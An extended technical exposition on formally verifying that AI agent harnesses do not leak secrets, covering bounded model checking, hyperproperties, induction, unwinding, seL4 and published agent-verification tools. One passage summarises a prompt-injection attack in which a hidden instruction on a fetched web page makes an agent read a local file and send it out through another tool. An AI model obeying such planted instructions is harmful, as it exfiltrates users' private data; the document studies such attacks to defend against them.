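That failure may be a false alarm, because the installed model might acknowledge every email regardless of the calendar. A counterexample shows only that some model could leak through this harness, not that the installed one does. Developers should still be slow to dismiss it, since prompt injection can make a well-behaved model act like a badly behaved one. Changing the harness, for example by having it acknowledge every email before the model reads the calendar, is safer than assuming something about the model, which would need its own evidence. Coarse labels also cause false alarms. For example, the flag t blocks SEND even if the calendar entry was a public holiday.

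Because the description leaves out the text, the check cannot determine whether the wording of an approved reply reveals the interview. It also gives no probability of a leak. Nor can it show that the assistant will do its job, because a model that may return anything may never do anything useful. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how several agents coordinate, similarly omits guarantees of eventual completion, because a reviewing agent may legitimately reject a draft repeatedly and requiring the process to end would rule out correct designs. A checker can at least look for one run that completes the task, which catches a harness so strict that no model could succeed.

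### What researchers have checked this way

Most of the published checks concern the order of actions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts a graph from agent workflows written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and edges lead to the possible next steps. Some checks look for faults in the graph, such as a step with no way onward. Others test rules about order by searching through combinations of a node and the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule.

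Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes that they wrote themselves. Five had structural faults, and ten lacked a human approval step. The researchers included typical mistakes on purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such faults are in practice. The search also found a missing review step that random test runs had not found. The largest search for an order rule covered only 24 combinations. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, but that time excludes the order rules. The method treats every branch as possible, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

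One of their rules requires a workflow that fetches personal data to call an anonymising tool within three steps. A workflow could run the tool, as required, and then email the original record, because the graph represents the order of steps but not which data each step uses.

*TraceFix* also checks order, using TLC to look for deadlocks and for two agents holding the same lock. So does *RECEIPT* (2026), which examines a small protocol between an agent and the programs it starts, allowing a program to exit between any two steps. The search found violations of five of the seven properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* mainly covers access rights, describing TLC checks of authorisation, session isolation and tool restrictions in an agent harness. OpenClaw pairs many of its models with a deliberately faulty version, to confirm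 that the check would catch a realistic bug. But the models are separate from the TypeScript code that runs, so the two can stop matching.

Two other works come closer to information flow. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attack in which an agent fetches a web page through one tool server. A hidden instruction on the page makes the agent read a local file through a second server and send the contents out through the first. Each server works as intended, so checking them separately does not reveal the attack. Zheng and colleagues turned the documentation of five agent protocols into TLA+ models. With the help of TLC, they identified 35 problems in the individual protocols and 30 more that appear only when protocols are combined. Their checks include whether untrusted content can gain authority over tool calls, which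 is a question of integrity.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) checks where data comes from as well as how secret it is. In its main example, an agent may email Alice the public fields of a private report once. The agent may propose any call, but a monitor allows the email only if its combined label is public, its body came from the tool that removes private fields, the address came from a designated directory and the permission is unused. The search runs the monitor's own compiled functions on a finite set of tool results, which avoids the drift that OpenClaw warns of, at least for that part of the system. It covers only the tool results that the application supplies, and it assumes that the tool removes the private fields. The example also had a loophole, because the agent could run that tool on an attacker's document instead of the report and use up the only permitted release.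 A rule about the tool's input closed this loophole while still allowing all six legitimate orders of steps. Like the TLA+ invariants, these label checks apply to one run at a time, so neither tests noninterference itself.

Dantas and colleagues found no study that had model-checked an agent on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. The verified systems they reviewed handled between 5 and 30 actions. Their sample is incomplete, since the main search ended in May 2026 and a later check found eleven eligible studies they had missed. The limit on task length applies mainly to methods that check the agent's plan, because the number of states grows exponentially with the plan's length. The guarded calendar machine has no such limit, since its two pairs of states cover runs of any length. Methods like Agentproof's need the workflow graph in advance, but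 most deployed agents decide their next step as they go. Checking several agents working at once is harder still, and both multi-agent studies in the survey avoided the problem by treating the group as one machine.

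## What does bounded model checking find, and what does it miss?

Visiting every state is infeasible for most agents. Bounded model checking avoids listing states, but it covers only runs up to a chosen length k. The checker builds a formula whose solutions are exactly the runs of at most k steps that break the property, and a solver looks for a solution. If it finds one, the developer gets a counterexample that shows every action in the run. If it proves there is none, no run of up to k steps breaks the property, but a longer run still might.

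### Writing runs as a formula

The formula has three parts. I(x) is true if x is an initial state. T(x, a, y) is true if action a takes the system from state x to state y. B(x) is true if x violates the property. For states x₀ to xₖ and actions a₁ to aₖ, the formula is

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, a₁, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, aₖ, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Repeating T once for each step is called unrolling. A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are true or false, and an SMT solver also handles numbers, text and arrays. Both fix some of the variables, work out what follows, and turn each contradiction into a new constraint. One contradiction can rule out an enormous number of runs at once.

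For noninterference, each state x contains two copies of the machine. The calendar machine's secret is a single bit, so one copy can have s = 0 and the other s = 1. Let m and o be the memory and outbox of the copy with s = 0, and m′ and o′ those of the copy with s = 1. In the plain version, T constrains step i as follows.

| Action aᵢ | Copy with s = 0 | Copy with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| READ | mᵢ = 0, oᵢ = oᵢ₋₁ | m′ᵢ = 1, o′ᵢ = o′ᵢ₋₁ |
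| SEND | mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁, oᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ | m′ᵢ = m′ᵢ₋₁, o′ᵢ = m′ᵢ₋₁ |
| THINK | mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁, oᵢ = oᵢ₋₁ | m′ᵢ = m′ᵢ₋₁, o′ᵢ = o′ᵢ₋₁ |

The initial-state predicate I requires all four bits to be 0, and the bad-state predicate B(xᵢ) is oᵢ ≠ o′ᵢ. The formula has only one action variable per step, so the copies must take the same actions.

Each state needs four bits and each action two, so the formula for bound k has 6k + 4 variables. At k = 50 that is 304 variables, although the machine has about 7 × 10²³ action sequences of that length. A short formula can still be hard to solve, because in the worst case a solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

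### The calendar machine, bound by bound

At bound 1, both memories still hold 0 when the only action happens. SEND would copy 0 into both outboxes, and READ and THINK don't change them, so the formula has no solution even though the machine leaks.

At bound 2, the outboxes still agree after the first step, so they must differ after the second. Only SEND changes an outbox, so a₂ is SEND. SEND copies m₁ and m′₁ into the outboxes, so m₁ and m′₁ must differ. Only READ makes the memories differ, so a₁ is READ. The only solution is READ followed by SEND, with 0 in one outbox and 1 in the other.

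In the guarded version, the flag t blocks SEND after any READ. The solver finds no leak in this version at any bound, but each result covers only runs up to the bound checked.

The stricter test lets the model act on what it reads, so the formula needs separate actions aᵢ and a′ᵢ for the two copies. These actions must be equal until the first READ. If the harness also offers the unguarded ACK action, the solver finds the leak at bound 2, where both copies perform READ, then one performs ACK and the other THINK.

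Bounded model checking is more likely to miss a fault that occurs late in a run. Suppose the harness shortens the model's context after every 50th step, keeps the memory m, and mistakenly resets t to 0. A READ in the first 50 steps followed by a SEND at step 51 leaks the secret, and no shorter run does, so a developer who checks every bound up to 50 finds no leak. Niessen (2024) states in *Finding counterexamples to hyperproperties* that the method detects a violation only if the counterexample is no longer than the bound. Code that runs rarely, such as clean-up or error recovery, is therefore a likely place for leaks that a bounded check misses.

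### When a bound amounts to a proof

A completeness threshold is a number k such that, if no run of up to k steps breaks the property, no run of any length does. For an invariant, one such number is the diameter, which is the number of steps on the shortest route from the start to the farthest reachable state. The paired guarded machine has a diameter of 1, because its only other state is one READ away from the start. Its empty result at bound 1 therefore proves the property. The plain machine has a diameter of 2, so its empty result at bound 1 did not prove the property.

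Those diameters came from listing all the states, and a developer who can do that doesn't need a solver. A solver can find an upper limit on the diameter without listing them. The shortest route to a state never visits the same state twice, so the diameter is at most the length of the longest run without a repeated state. If the solver shows that every run of k + 1 steps repeats a state, then k is large enough.

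This limit is seldom usable for an agent, because any variable that changes at every step makes every state new. A harness with a 32-bit message counter can run for about 4.3 billion steps before a state must recur, even if the counter has nothing to do with the secret. The context causes the same problem because it grows with each message. Leaving out variables that no check depends on helps, but somebody has to justify each omission.

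If the harness stops every task after N tool calls, a check up to bound N also covers a whole task, whatever the diameter is. But it can miss leaks that span tasks if memory persists between them. Suppose the harness keeps m between tasks but resets t. The assistant can then READ in one task and SEND at the start of the next, and a check that begins with an empty memory will not find the leak. If the developer lets the first state contain any saved memory, the solver finds this leak at bound 1, but it may also report leaks from memories that could never arise. Without a usable threshold or a step limit, proving the property for runs of every length takes a different method, such as induction.

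### When another run has to exist

Researchers usually write properties of several runs in HyperLTL, a logic that extends linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes one run, using □ for "at every step from now on" and ◇ for "now or at some later step". HyperLTL adds names for runs and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all runs") and ∃ ("there exists a run"). With a(π) for the actions of run π and o(π) for its outbox, the calendar machine's noninterference property is

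∀π. ∀π′. □(a(π) = a(π′)) → □(o(π) = o(π′)).

To refute it, a solver needs to find two runs, which is the kind of search that SAT and SMT solvers do.

Generalised noninterference, the weaker property for systems that make unpredictable choices, is harder. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, write it as

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. □(o(π) = o(π″) ∧ l(π) = l(π″) ∧ h(π′) = h(π″)),

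where h is the secret input, l the public input and o the public output. Their example is a program that compares h with l. If h is larger, the program outputs l plus an arbitrary natural number. Otherwise it picks an arbitrary natural number and outputs that number or l, whichever is larger. Either way, the output can be any number from l upwards, so an observer learns nothing about h. Two runs with the same inputs can still produce different outputs, so the program fails ordinary noninterference but satisfies the generalised form.

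Two runs are not enough to refute the generalised property. A counterexample consists of runs π and π′ for which every possible π″ fails, and the formula has to express "every". This calls for a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), in which some variables mean "there is a value" and others "for every value". Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020), in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, introduced the first bounded model checker for HyperLTL on this basis. For a property of the form ∀A. ∃B, their formula is roughly

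∃A. ∀B. run(A) ∧ (run(B) → mismatch(A, B)),

where run(A) is the unrolled condition that the variables A describe a real run of k steps. The arrow is needed because "for every B" includes assignments that describe no run at all, and these must not count as matches.

If a system has one secret bit and always outputs it, the solver can choose a run π with secret 0 and output 0, and a run π′ with secret 1. The property then requires a third run with secret 1 and output 0. No such run exists, so the property fails. Clarkson and Schneider's system, which may output 0, 1 or the secret, always has a suitable third run.

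Complete checking can be much harder when a property mixes quantifiers. For a system with n states, Hsu and colleagues give a worst case of n² for a property with two "for all" (∀) quantifiers, and n × 2ⁿ for one that mixes ∀ and ∃. With 100 states, these are 10,000 and about 10³². In their experiments, QBF solving was nevertheless faster than replacing each quantifier with a long list of cases and using a SAT solver.

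Hsu and colleagues also had to decide what to assume about the steps after k. Under their pessimistic semantics, anything that still has to happen counts as never happening, so any counterexample the solver finds is real. Under their optimistic semantics, it counts as happening later, so finding no counterexample can prove the property. For example, if the search finds no run of the assistant that goes k steps without replying, it has proved that the assistant always replies eventually. A bounded search can refute noninterference, but it can prove it only if the system halts within the bound, because otherwise the outboxes could start to differ after step k. Hsu and colleagues define halting versions of both semantics for that case.

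### HyperQB and the shared buffer

The checker, now called HyperQB, includes a case study of an intransitive policy, *Intransitive Non-interference (NuSMV)*. In it, a secret process S and an unclassified process U share a buffer, and a scheduler is allowed to relay information from S to U. The policy is S → scheduler → U, the same shape as H → D → L. The check compares only pairs of runs in which the scheduler makes the same choices, and requires U to observe the same things in both.

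Pacheco (2026) ran HyperQB on this buffer in *OmegaHyper*, as part of a wider comparison of tools. HyperQB found a violation in the version without a scheduler, while the version with a scheduler satisfied two forms of the requirement. One is observational determinism, under which runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, and the other follows Goguen and Meseguer's definition. Each answer took less than a tenth of a second. The scheduled buffer fails observational determinism if the check ignores the scheduler's special role, much as the calendar machine with a release step failed the purge test.

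This condition is stricter than IP-security. In the calendar machine with a release step, that step makes the same choice in the run d and the run h, d, but the contact sees 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the machine would fail the condition if D took the scheduler's place. The condition allows secrets to influence which actions the intermediary takes, but not the data that those actions carry. A developer whose release step copies data could instead compare runs in which the released values are the same. The check would then show whether the contact learns anything beyond those values, but not whether the values themselves reveal too much.

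The buffer models are tiny compared with an agent, with on the order of 10⁵ or 10⁶ reachable states for a pair of copies. The October 2025 revision of *HyperQB* (Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes version 2.0, which uses both SMT and QBF solvers and can handle some programs with infinitely many states. It also accepts A-HLTL, a variant of HyperLTL for comparing runs that proceed at different speeds, as two runs of an agent often do. HyperQB has been criticized, including in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, for returning counterexamples as raw solver output. According to its current manual, its graphical interface can now display them as diagrams.

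### Bounded tools against complete ones

Pacheco compared HyperQB with its main competing tools on 120 published problems, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. One of them, HyperLasso, is a bounded tool that looks for runs ending in a loop, so that a finite formula can describe infinite behaviour. AutoHyper and Pacheco's own OmegaHyper are complete, so they can prove or refute any HyperLTL property of a finite system, given enough time and memory. They do this by listing the system's states and combining them with an automaton that represents the formula. OmegaHyper saves space by not listing separately every value of variables that never change or that change arbitrarily at each step.

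In one of the problems, a program with three threads compares a secret PIN with a counter that decreases each round, and the result affects a public output. The property is that for every run there is another with a different PIN and the same final output. With a three-bit PIN and an arbitrary starting value for the counter, the lowest bit of the output is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001. HyperLasso found this leak in 1.8 seconds and OmegaHyper in 0.7. In a corrected version, the counter starts below the PIN, so the two never match. OmegaHyper proved that version secure in 0.5 seconds, but no bounded tool reached a conclusion.

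Across the whole comparison, OmegaHyper decided 113 of the 120 problems, including 37 that no bounded tool decided. Deciding 34 of those 37 required proving that no counterexample or witness exists, and Pacheco judges that the completeness threshold was far too high for the bounded tools to reach. The bounded tools decided four problems that OmegaHyper could not, all with short witnesses in very large models of roughly 10¹² to 10³⁰ states. On some faulty systems that both kinds of tool could handle, a bounded tool was up to a hundred times faster.

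Pacheco also co-wrote HyperLasso, so the comparison is not independent. The bounded tools used the bounds set by the original benchmarks. Larger bounds might have revealed more faults, but they would not have supplied the missing proofs. Even so, there is a fairly clear case for agent developers to start with a bounded tool, while the harness probably still has faults, and switch to a complete method once the bounded tool stops finding any.

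Programs with unbounded numbers need other methods. Beutner and Finkbeiner treat the search for the third run as a game. One player moves through the runs covered by the property's "for all", and the other builds the matching run step by step. If the second player can always keep the runs matched, the property holds. The method can fail when the right move depends on what the first player does later, so their tool HyPA also lets the second player advance one run before the other.

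### Bounds on an agent's tool calls

Published bounded checks of tool-using agents mostly cover rules about single runs. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests of whether agents follow written procedures and uses an SMT solver to check those tests. For example, a test may require that the tool for assigning a warehouse picker run only after the tool for checking inventory. The solver's formula covers tool-call sequences up to a preset length h. If step i uses a tool, that tool's preconditions must hold at position i, and its effects constrain position i + 1.

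*MANTRA* then looks for disagreements between the tests and a separate formal description of the procedure. It runs one search for a sequence of calls that passes the tests but breaks the procedure, and another for a sequence that follows the procedure but fails a test. The formula contains no language model, so the results don't depend on which sequences an agent is likely to choose. If neither search finds a sequence, this means only that the tests and the description agree on sequences of up to h calls, and both could still omit the same rule.

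*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a check closer to the harness. It covers skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as network access or reading files, and the property to verify is that a run never uses any other capability. Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request any tool call, and assumes that the harness intercepts every request before it takes effect. Alfredo Metere's consultancy, Metere Consulting, distributes the framework that implements the check.

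Metere considers skills with at most ten declared capabilities and sessions of at most eight calls. Each call has up to 11 possible outcomes, the ten capabilities and one for anything undeclared, so an eight-call session has up to 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences. That is few enough to check exhaustively, but each further call multiplies the number by 11, and real tasks can run to hundreds of calls.

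The property is also a form of access control. A calendar skill that declares "read the calendar" and "send email" passes this check at every bound, including on a run where it reads the calendar and then sends an email.

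## How can induction cover runs of any length?

A bounded check of the calendar assistant stops after k steps, but the assistant may keep running. Induction covers every later step by checking that the system starts in a good state and that no single step leads from a good state to a bad one. Let I(x) and T(x, a, y) describe initial states and steps, as in the bounded formula, and let P(x) be true if state x satisfies the property. The two checks are

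I(x) → P(x), for every state x (the base case);

P(x) ∧ T(x, a, y) → P(y), for all states x and y and every action a (the inductive step).

If both hold, P is an inductive invariant and is true after any number of steps, because each step preserves it. The formulas contain T only once, so their size doesn't depend on the length of the run.

### The guarded calendar machine, proved secure

The proof compares two copies of the guarded machine that perform the same actions. The copy with s = 0 has memory m, outbox o and flag t, and the copy with s = 1 has m′, o′ and t′. Noninterference requires the outboxes to be equal, so P is o = o′.

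The base case holds because all six bits start at 0. The inductive step fails, and a solver might return this pair of states as the reason:

t = t′ = 0, o = o′ = 0, m = 0, m′ = 1.

The outboxes agree in this state, but SEND would put 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the state is a counterexample to induction. No run reaches it, because only READ can make the memories differ and READ also sets both flags to 1. The inductive step still has to cover it, because its only assumption about the starting state is that the outboxes agree.

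The remedy is to prove a stronger property that excludes this pair:

o = o′ ∧ t = t′ ∧ (t = 0 → m = m′).

It adds that the flags agree, and that the memories agree while the flags are 0. All of this holds at the start, and each action preserves it.

| Action | Outboxes | Flags | Memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | don't change | both become 1 | may differ, since the flags are now 1 |
| SEND, flags 0 | both receive the same value, since the memories agree | don't change | don't change |
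| SEND, flags 1 | don't change | don't change | don't change |
| THINK | don't change | don't change | don't change |

The stronger property is easier to prove because the inductive step can assume more. Both additions are necessary. Without "the flags agree", for example, the solver could start from t = 0, t′ = 1, m = m′ = 1 and o = o′ = 0, from which SEND changes only one outbox.

The argument doesn't depend on the memory being a single bit, so it also works when s is the whole calendar and m and o are texts of any length, no matter how many contexts are possible. The same invariant proves the stricter version of noninterference, in which the model may act on what it reads, because the copies can act differently only once the flags are 1.

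Induction also finds the late fault that the bounded check missed, in which the harness wrongly resets t to 0 after every 50th step. The solver only has to consider one step, from a state where the flags are 1 and the memories differ to one where the flags are 0 and the memories still differ. Here a run reaches the first state, so the leak is real. But the inductive step can also fail because of a state that no run reaches, so the developer has to check whether each failure is a real leak.

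### Assuming the property for several steps

k-induction strengthens the assumption in a different way. It leaves the property alone and assumes that it has held for k consecutive states. The base case is a bounded check of runs of up to k − 1 steps:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, a₁, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₂, aₖ₋₁, xₖ₋₁) → P(x₀) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ₋₁).

The inductive step starts from any state x₀, reachable or not:

P(x₀) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(x₀, a₁, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, aₖ, xₖ) → P(xₖ).

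With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. A property that passes for one k also passes for every larger k.

If the guarded machine had only READ and SEND, 2-induction would prove the bare property that the outboxes agree. The base case holds because one action from the start leaves both outboxes at 0. For the inductive step, suppose the outboxes agree in x₀ and x₁ but differ in x₂. Only SEND changes an outbox, so a₂ is SEND, and at least one flag is 0 in x₁. Then a₁ can't be READ, because READ sets both flags to 1. It can't be SEND either, because repeating SEND with the same memories and flags changes nothing, so the outboxes would already have differed in x₁.

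THINK breaks this proof for every k. The solver can start from the unreachable pair above, perform THINK k − 1 times and then SEND. That gives k states in which the outboxes agree, followed by one in which they differ.

Requiring the states x₀ to xₖ to all be different restores the proof. With k = 2, a₁ can no longer be THINK, because x₁ would equal x₀. The restriction is sound because the shortest run to a violation never repeats a state, so if any violation exists, the restricted check covers one. It also makes k-induction complete for finite systems, since a path with more states than the system has must repeat one.

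For an agent, though, that k may be far too large to check. If the harness keeps a 32-bit message counter, each THINK produces a new state, so the solver can again postpone SEND for billions of steps. Leaving the counter out of the model helps, and so does adding the missing facts about flags and memories.

*Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) gives a short program with the same problem. A variable, here called the phase, cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program adds 1 to x₁ in phase 1 and to x₂ in phase 2, and the property to prove is that x₁ = x₂ whenever the phase returns to 1. k-induction fails for every k because the solver can start with the phase at −k and x₁ ≠ x₂, and the program then takes k + 1 rounds to reach phase 1. The restriction to distinct states doesn't rule out this path, because the phase rises in each round. Supplying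 a separately proved fact helps, and stronger facts allow a smaller k.

| Fact supplied | k that proves the property |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| the phase is at least 1 | 4 |
| the phase is from 1 to 4, and x₁ = x₂ except in phase 2 | 2 |
| the same, and x₁ = x₂ + 1 in phase 2 | 1 |

Beyer and colleagues generate such facts automatically while k-induction runs, starting with those that take little computation, such as ranges of values. They use a fact only after proving it. ESBMC, a competing tool, kept the initial values of some variables in the inductive step and wrongly concluded that a faulty variant of the program was safe.

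### Unwinding

For policies with several domains, the definitions of security compare a run with a version from which some actions have been deleted, so the two runs don't stay in step. Unwinding adapts induction to this. For each domain u, the prover chooses an equivalence relation x ~u y, meaning roughly that u can't tell states x and y apart. Write x·a for the state after action a in state x. Rushby's conditions concern single steps:

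| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| output consistency | if x ~u y, then u observes the same thing in x and y |
| step consistency | if x ~u y, then x·a ~u y·a |
| local respect | if the domain of a has no arrow to u, then x ~u x·a |

Security then follows by induction along the run. If the purge test keeps an action, both runs take it, and step consistency keeps their states related. If the test deletes the action, only the original run takes it, and local respect keeps the states related. Output consistency then ensures that u sees the same thing at the end of both runs. The relation is thus an inductive invariant of two copies of the system, one of which waits whenever an action is deleted.

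A machine is P-secure exactly when such relations exist, so the calendar machine with a release step has none. The owner's action h sets the bit b to 1, and the release action d copies b to the outbox. The merging algorithm builds the smallest relations that satisfy local respect and step consistency, and it stops and rejects this machine when they break output consistency.

For intransitive policies, Rushby therefore weakens step consistency, requiring x·a and y·a to be related for u only when x and y are related both for u and for the domain that performs a. The calendar machine satisfies this weaker condition if two states are related for L when their outboxes agree, and for H and D when their values of b agree. If two states are related for both L and D, then d copies the same value of b to both outboxes. Local respect also holds, because the action h doesn't touch the outbox.

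Rushby proved that these weaker conditions imply IP-security, and van der Meyden strengthened the conclusion to TA-security. But the conditions are incomplete, because some TA-secure machines have no relations on their states that satisfy them. Suppose the contact can also book Thursday, with an action c that sets b to 1, and that H and D observe nothing. Let x be the initial state and y the state with b = 1 and an empty outbox.

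1. The action h leads from x to y, and H has no arrow to L, so x ~L y.
2. The action c also leads from x to y, and L has no arrow to D, so x ~D y.
3. The weakened step consistency then requires x·d ~L y·d, but the contact observes 0 in x·d and 1 in y·d.

The machine is still TA-secure, because the contact may learn of h through D and already knows about its own booking. The proof fails because the state doesn't record who set the bit. A TA-secure machine always has a weak unwinding if the state also includes the history of actions, but that makes the state space infinite.

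Eggert and colleagues avoid the problem by using a separate relation for each pair of an observer u and a hidden domain v. If v has no arrow to u, the relation connects the states before and after each action of v. Related states must look the same to u, and they must stay related after any action by a domain that v has no arrow to. In the example, with L as observer and H as hidden domain, related states don't have to stay related after d because H may inform D. The contact's own actions never change the outbox, so the machine passes.

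They prove that a machine is IP-secure exactly when such relations exist. The difficult part is showing that an insecure machine always fails the conditions. Take the shortest evidence of insecurity, which consists of a hidden action a and the later actions that make its effect visible to u. Suppose one of those later actions, b, belongs to a domain that may learn about a. Then b must also be hidden from u, or ipurge would have kept a. If deleting b changes what u sees, b and the actions after it are shorter evidence. Otherwise, deleting b leaves shorter evidence. So the shortest evidence contains no such b. The conditions would therefore carry the relation from a to the end, but u sees a difference there, so the machine fails them.

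TA-security also needs relations that hide the order of two actions, a and b. Each relation starts by linking the state reached by doing a then b to the state reached by doing b then a, where the domains of a and b are not allowed to inform each other and at least one is not allowed to inform u. The relation must still hold after any action by a domain that is not allowed to learn from both. Because these conditions concern only single steps, they also suit theorem provers and systems with infinitely many states.

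This form of unwinding compares deterministic runs. If a system makes visible random choices, the property may instead require that every run has a matching one. Correnson and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness*, prove such properties by relating the states of two copies of the system so that, for every step one copy takes, the other can take a matching step that keeps the two related. The prover can extend the relation during the proof instead of guessing all of it in advance.

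Induction can also account for the content of a release. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) treats programs with annotations such as "assume that both runs agree on whether Thursday is taken". Pairs of runs that disagree on an approved value drop out of the comparison, and the remaining pairs must produce the same visible outputs. Naumann proves that a condition of this kind guarantees that observers learn only what the annotations permit, and the condition can be established by induction on execution steps. Naumann co-wrote a 2018 paper that claimed a similar theorem, but its proof had a significant flaw. Naumann has since corrected the definitions and used the coding agent Claude Code to complete a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq has checked. The checking exposed further errors of detail in a correction announced in 2018.

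### The seL4 kernel

Unwinding has scaled to seL4, a working operating-system microkernel. A microkernel is a small core that manages memory, threads and communication and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce an information-flow policy between partitions, which are groups of programs and their memory. They assumed that every program running after start-up is malicious and cooperates with the others to break the policy.

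Their property, nonleakage, is a variant of intransitive noninterference. If two reachable states agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that may pass information to partition p during the next n steps, including p itself, then p must have the same contents after n steps from either state. Partitions run on a fixed timetable that everyone may know, so the property protects what other partitions contain and do, but not the fact that they have run.

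Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012), had reduced this to a condition on one step. After the step, the contents of p may depend only on what p held before, the scheduler's data and, if the policy allows it to inform p, the running partition. Nonleakage also implies this condition, as the case n = 1, so the two are equivalent. The kernel has to look up which partition is running, so the scheduler could become a channel. The policy lets the scheduler inform every partition but lets no partition inform the scheduler, and the proof confirms that the kernel complies.

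The researchers used the condition to prove nonleakage for an abstract specification, which is much simpler than the C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the specification permits everything the code does. Nonleakage carries over from the specification to the code, but only because it allows no visible nondeterminism. Wherever the specification left a visible choice open, the code might have used a secret to make that choice, so the team had to make the specification more precise.

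The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months. About 26 went to the information-flow proof, 23 to making the specification more deterministic and 2 to a new scheduler. The proof has 27,756 lines. The team had to change no C code apart from the scheduler and one small simplification, but it found channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so deleting a reference could reveal whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference where no partition can reach it.

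The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct.
- The initial configuration matches the policy.
- Devices do not write directly to memory, and programs check devices for new data instead of receiving interrupts.

The proof does not cover timing. One partition may learn about another from how quickly a shared cache responds, or from a system call that overruns its time slice. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), later work extended seL4's proofs to 64-bit RISC-V processors, but the information-flow proofs still did not address timing channels. The theorem would therefore not cover an outsider who measures how long an agent takes to reply, even if the agent ran on seL4.

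### Finding the invariant

Finding the invariant takes most of the ingenuity in an inductive proof. Counterexamples to induction can guide the search, because if the property is true, each one is an unreachable state that the invariant must exclude.

The IC3 algorithm automates the search for an inductive condition. It maintains a series of conditions, the i-th of which holds in every state reachable within i steps. When a state that meets the latest condition could lead to a violation, IC3 works backwards through its predecessors. It either reaches an initial state, which means the violation is real, or shows that the state is unreachable within that many steps. If the state is unreachable, IC3 drops as many of its details as it can, to exclude many similar states at once. When two successive conditions are the same, that condition is inductive.

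In the calendar machine, the counterexample had t = t′ = 0, m = 0 and m′ = 1. Only "t′ = 0 and m′ = 1" is needed to make it unreachable, since the memory starts at 0 and READ changes the flag along with it. Excluding this combination removes 16 of the 64 possible pairs. Continuing in this way can lead to the invariant

m = 0 ∧ o = 0 ∧ o′ = 0 ∧ (t′ = 1 ∨ m′ = 0).

This proves the machine secure without comparing the two copies, but it works only because the memory starts empty. If the assistant started with saved notes that were the same in both copies, the invariant would have to include the condition that the memories agree.

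Comparisons can require a great deal of computation in IC3, which usually builds its conditions from clauses, each a list of alternatives about single bits. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders and should get the same result. The invariant is a single equation over the intermediate values, r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄. The number of clauses needed to express it for W-bit numbers grows at least as fast as 2^W, which is about 65,000 for 16 bits.

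When two copies fall out of step, the proof also needs a way to line them up. *Property Directed Self Composition* searches for the alignment and the invariant together, building both from simple conditions supplied by the user. For the array program described earlier, which searches for a position and then pads its running time, the eight conditions supplied can't express how far apart the copies' counters get in lockstep. The algorithm finds a schedule in which whichever copy finishes searching first moves on alone to its padding loop, and then one copy's padding runs alongside the other's searching. The counters stay equal throughout, so the invariant is simple. Trying every schedule that eight conditions can describe could require examining about 2²⁵⁶ of them. The algorithm instead rules out schedules as proof attempts fail, which reduces the worst case from doubly to singly exponential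 in the number of conditions.

Su and colleagues' system, CIll, uses a language model to guess invariants. It gives ChatGPT-5.2 the source code of a hardware design and a counterexample to induction, and the model proposes extra conditions called helper assertions. CIll first uses a bounded check to look for runs that break these assertions. It then tests whether they exclude the counterexample, and uses IC3 and k-induction with k = 3 to try to prove them together with the original property. It returns any failure to the model as a new counterexample. The model may not change the design or add assumptions, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

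Su and colleagues started from 222 checks of whether three processor designs follow the RISC-V instruction set. Existing tools, given five hours for each, solved 146, and the team ran CIll on the remaining 76.

| Processor | Checks | Unsolved by existing tools | Of those, proved by CIll |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 85 | 38 | 38, one of them after the time limit |
| SERV | 42 | 33 | 0 |

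The proofs that succeeded within the limit took from 14 minutes to 4.3 hours and needed 2 to 44 helper assertions. The model's reasoning took most of that time, rather than the solvers. For related instructions, starting from the assertions of an earlier proof usually cut the time to 10 to 30 minutes. The checks of multiplication and division used simplified arithmetic, and CIll could not prove the eight PicoRV32 checks with the real operations.

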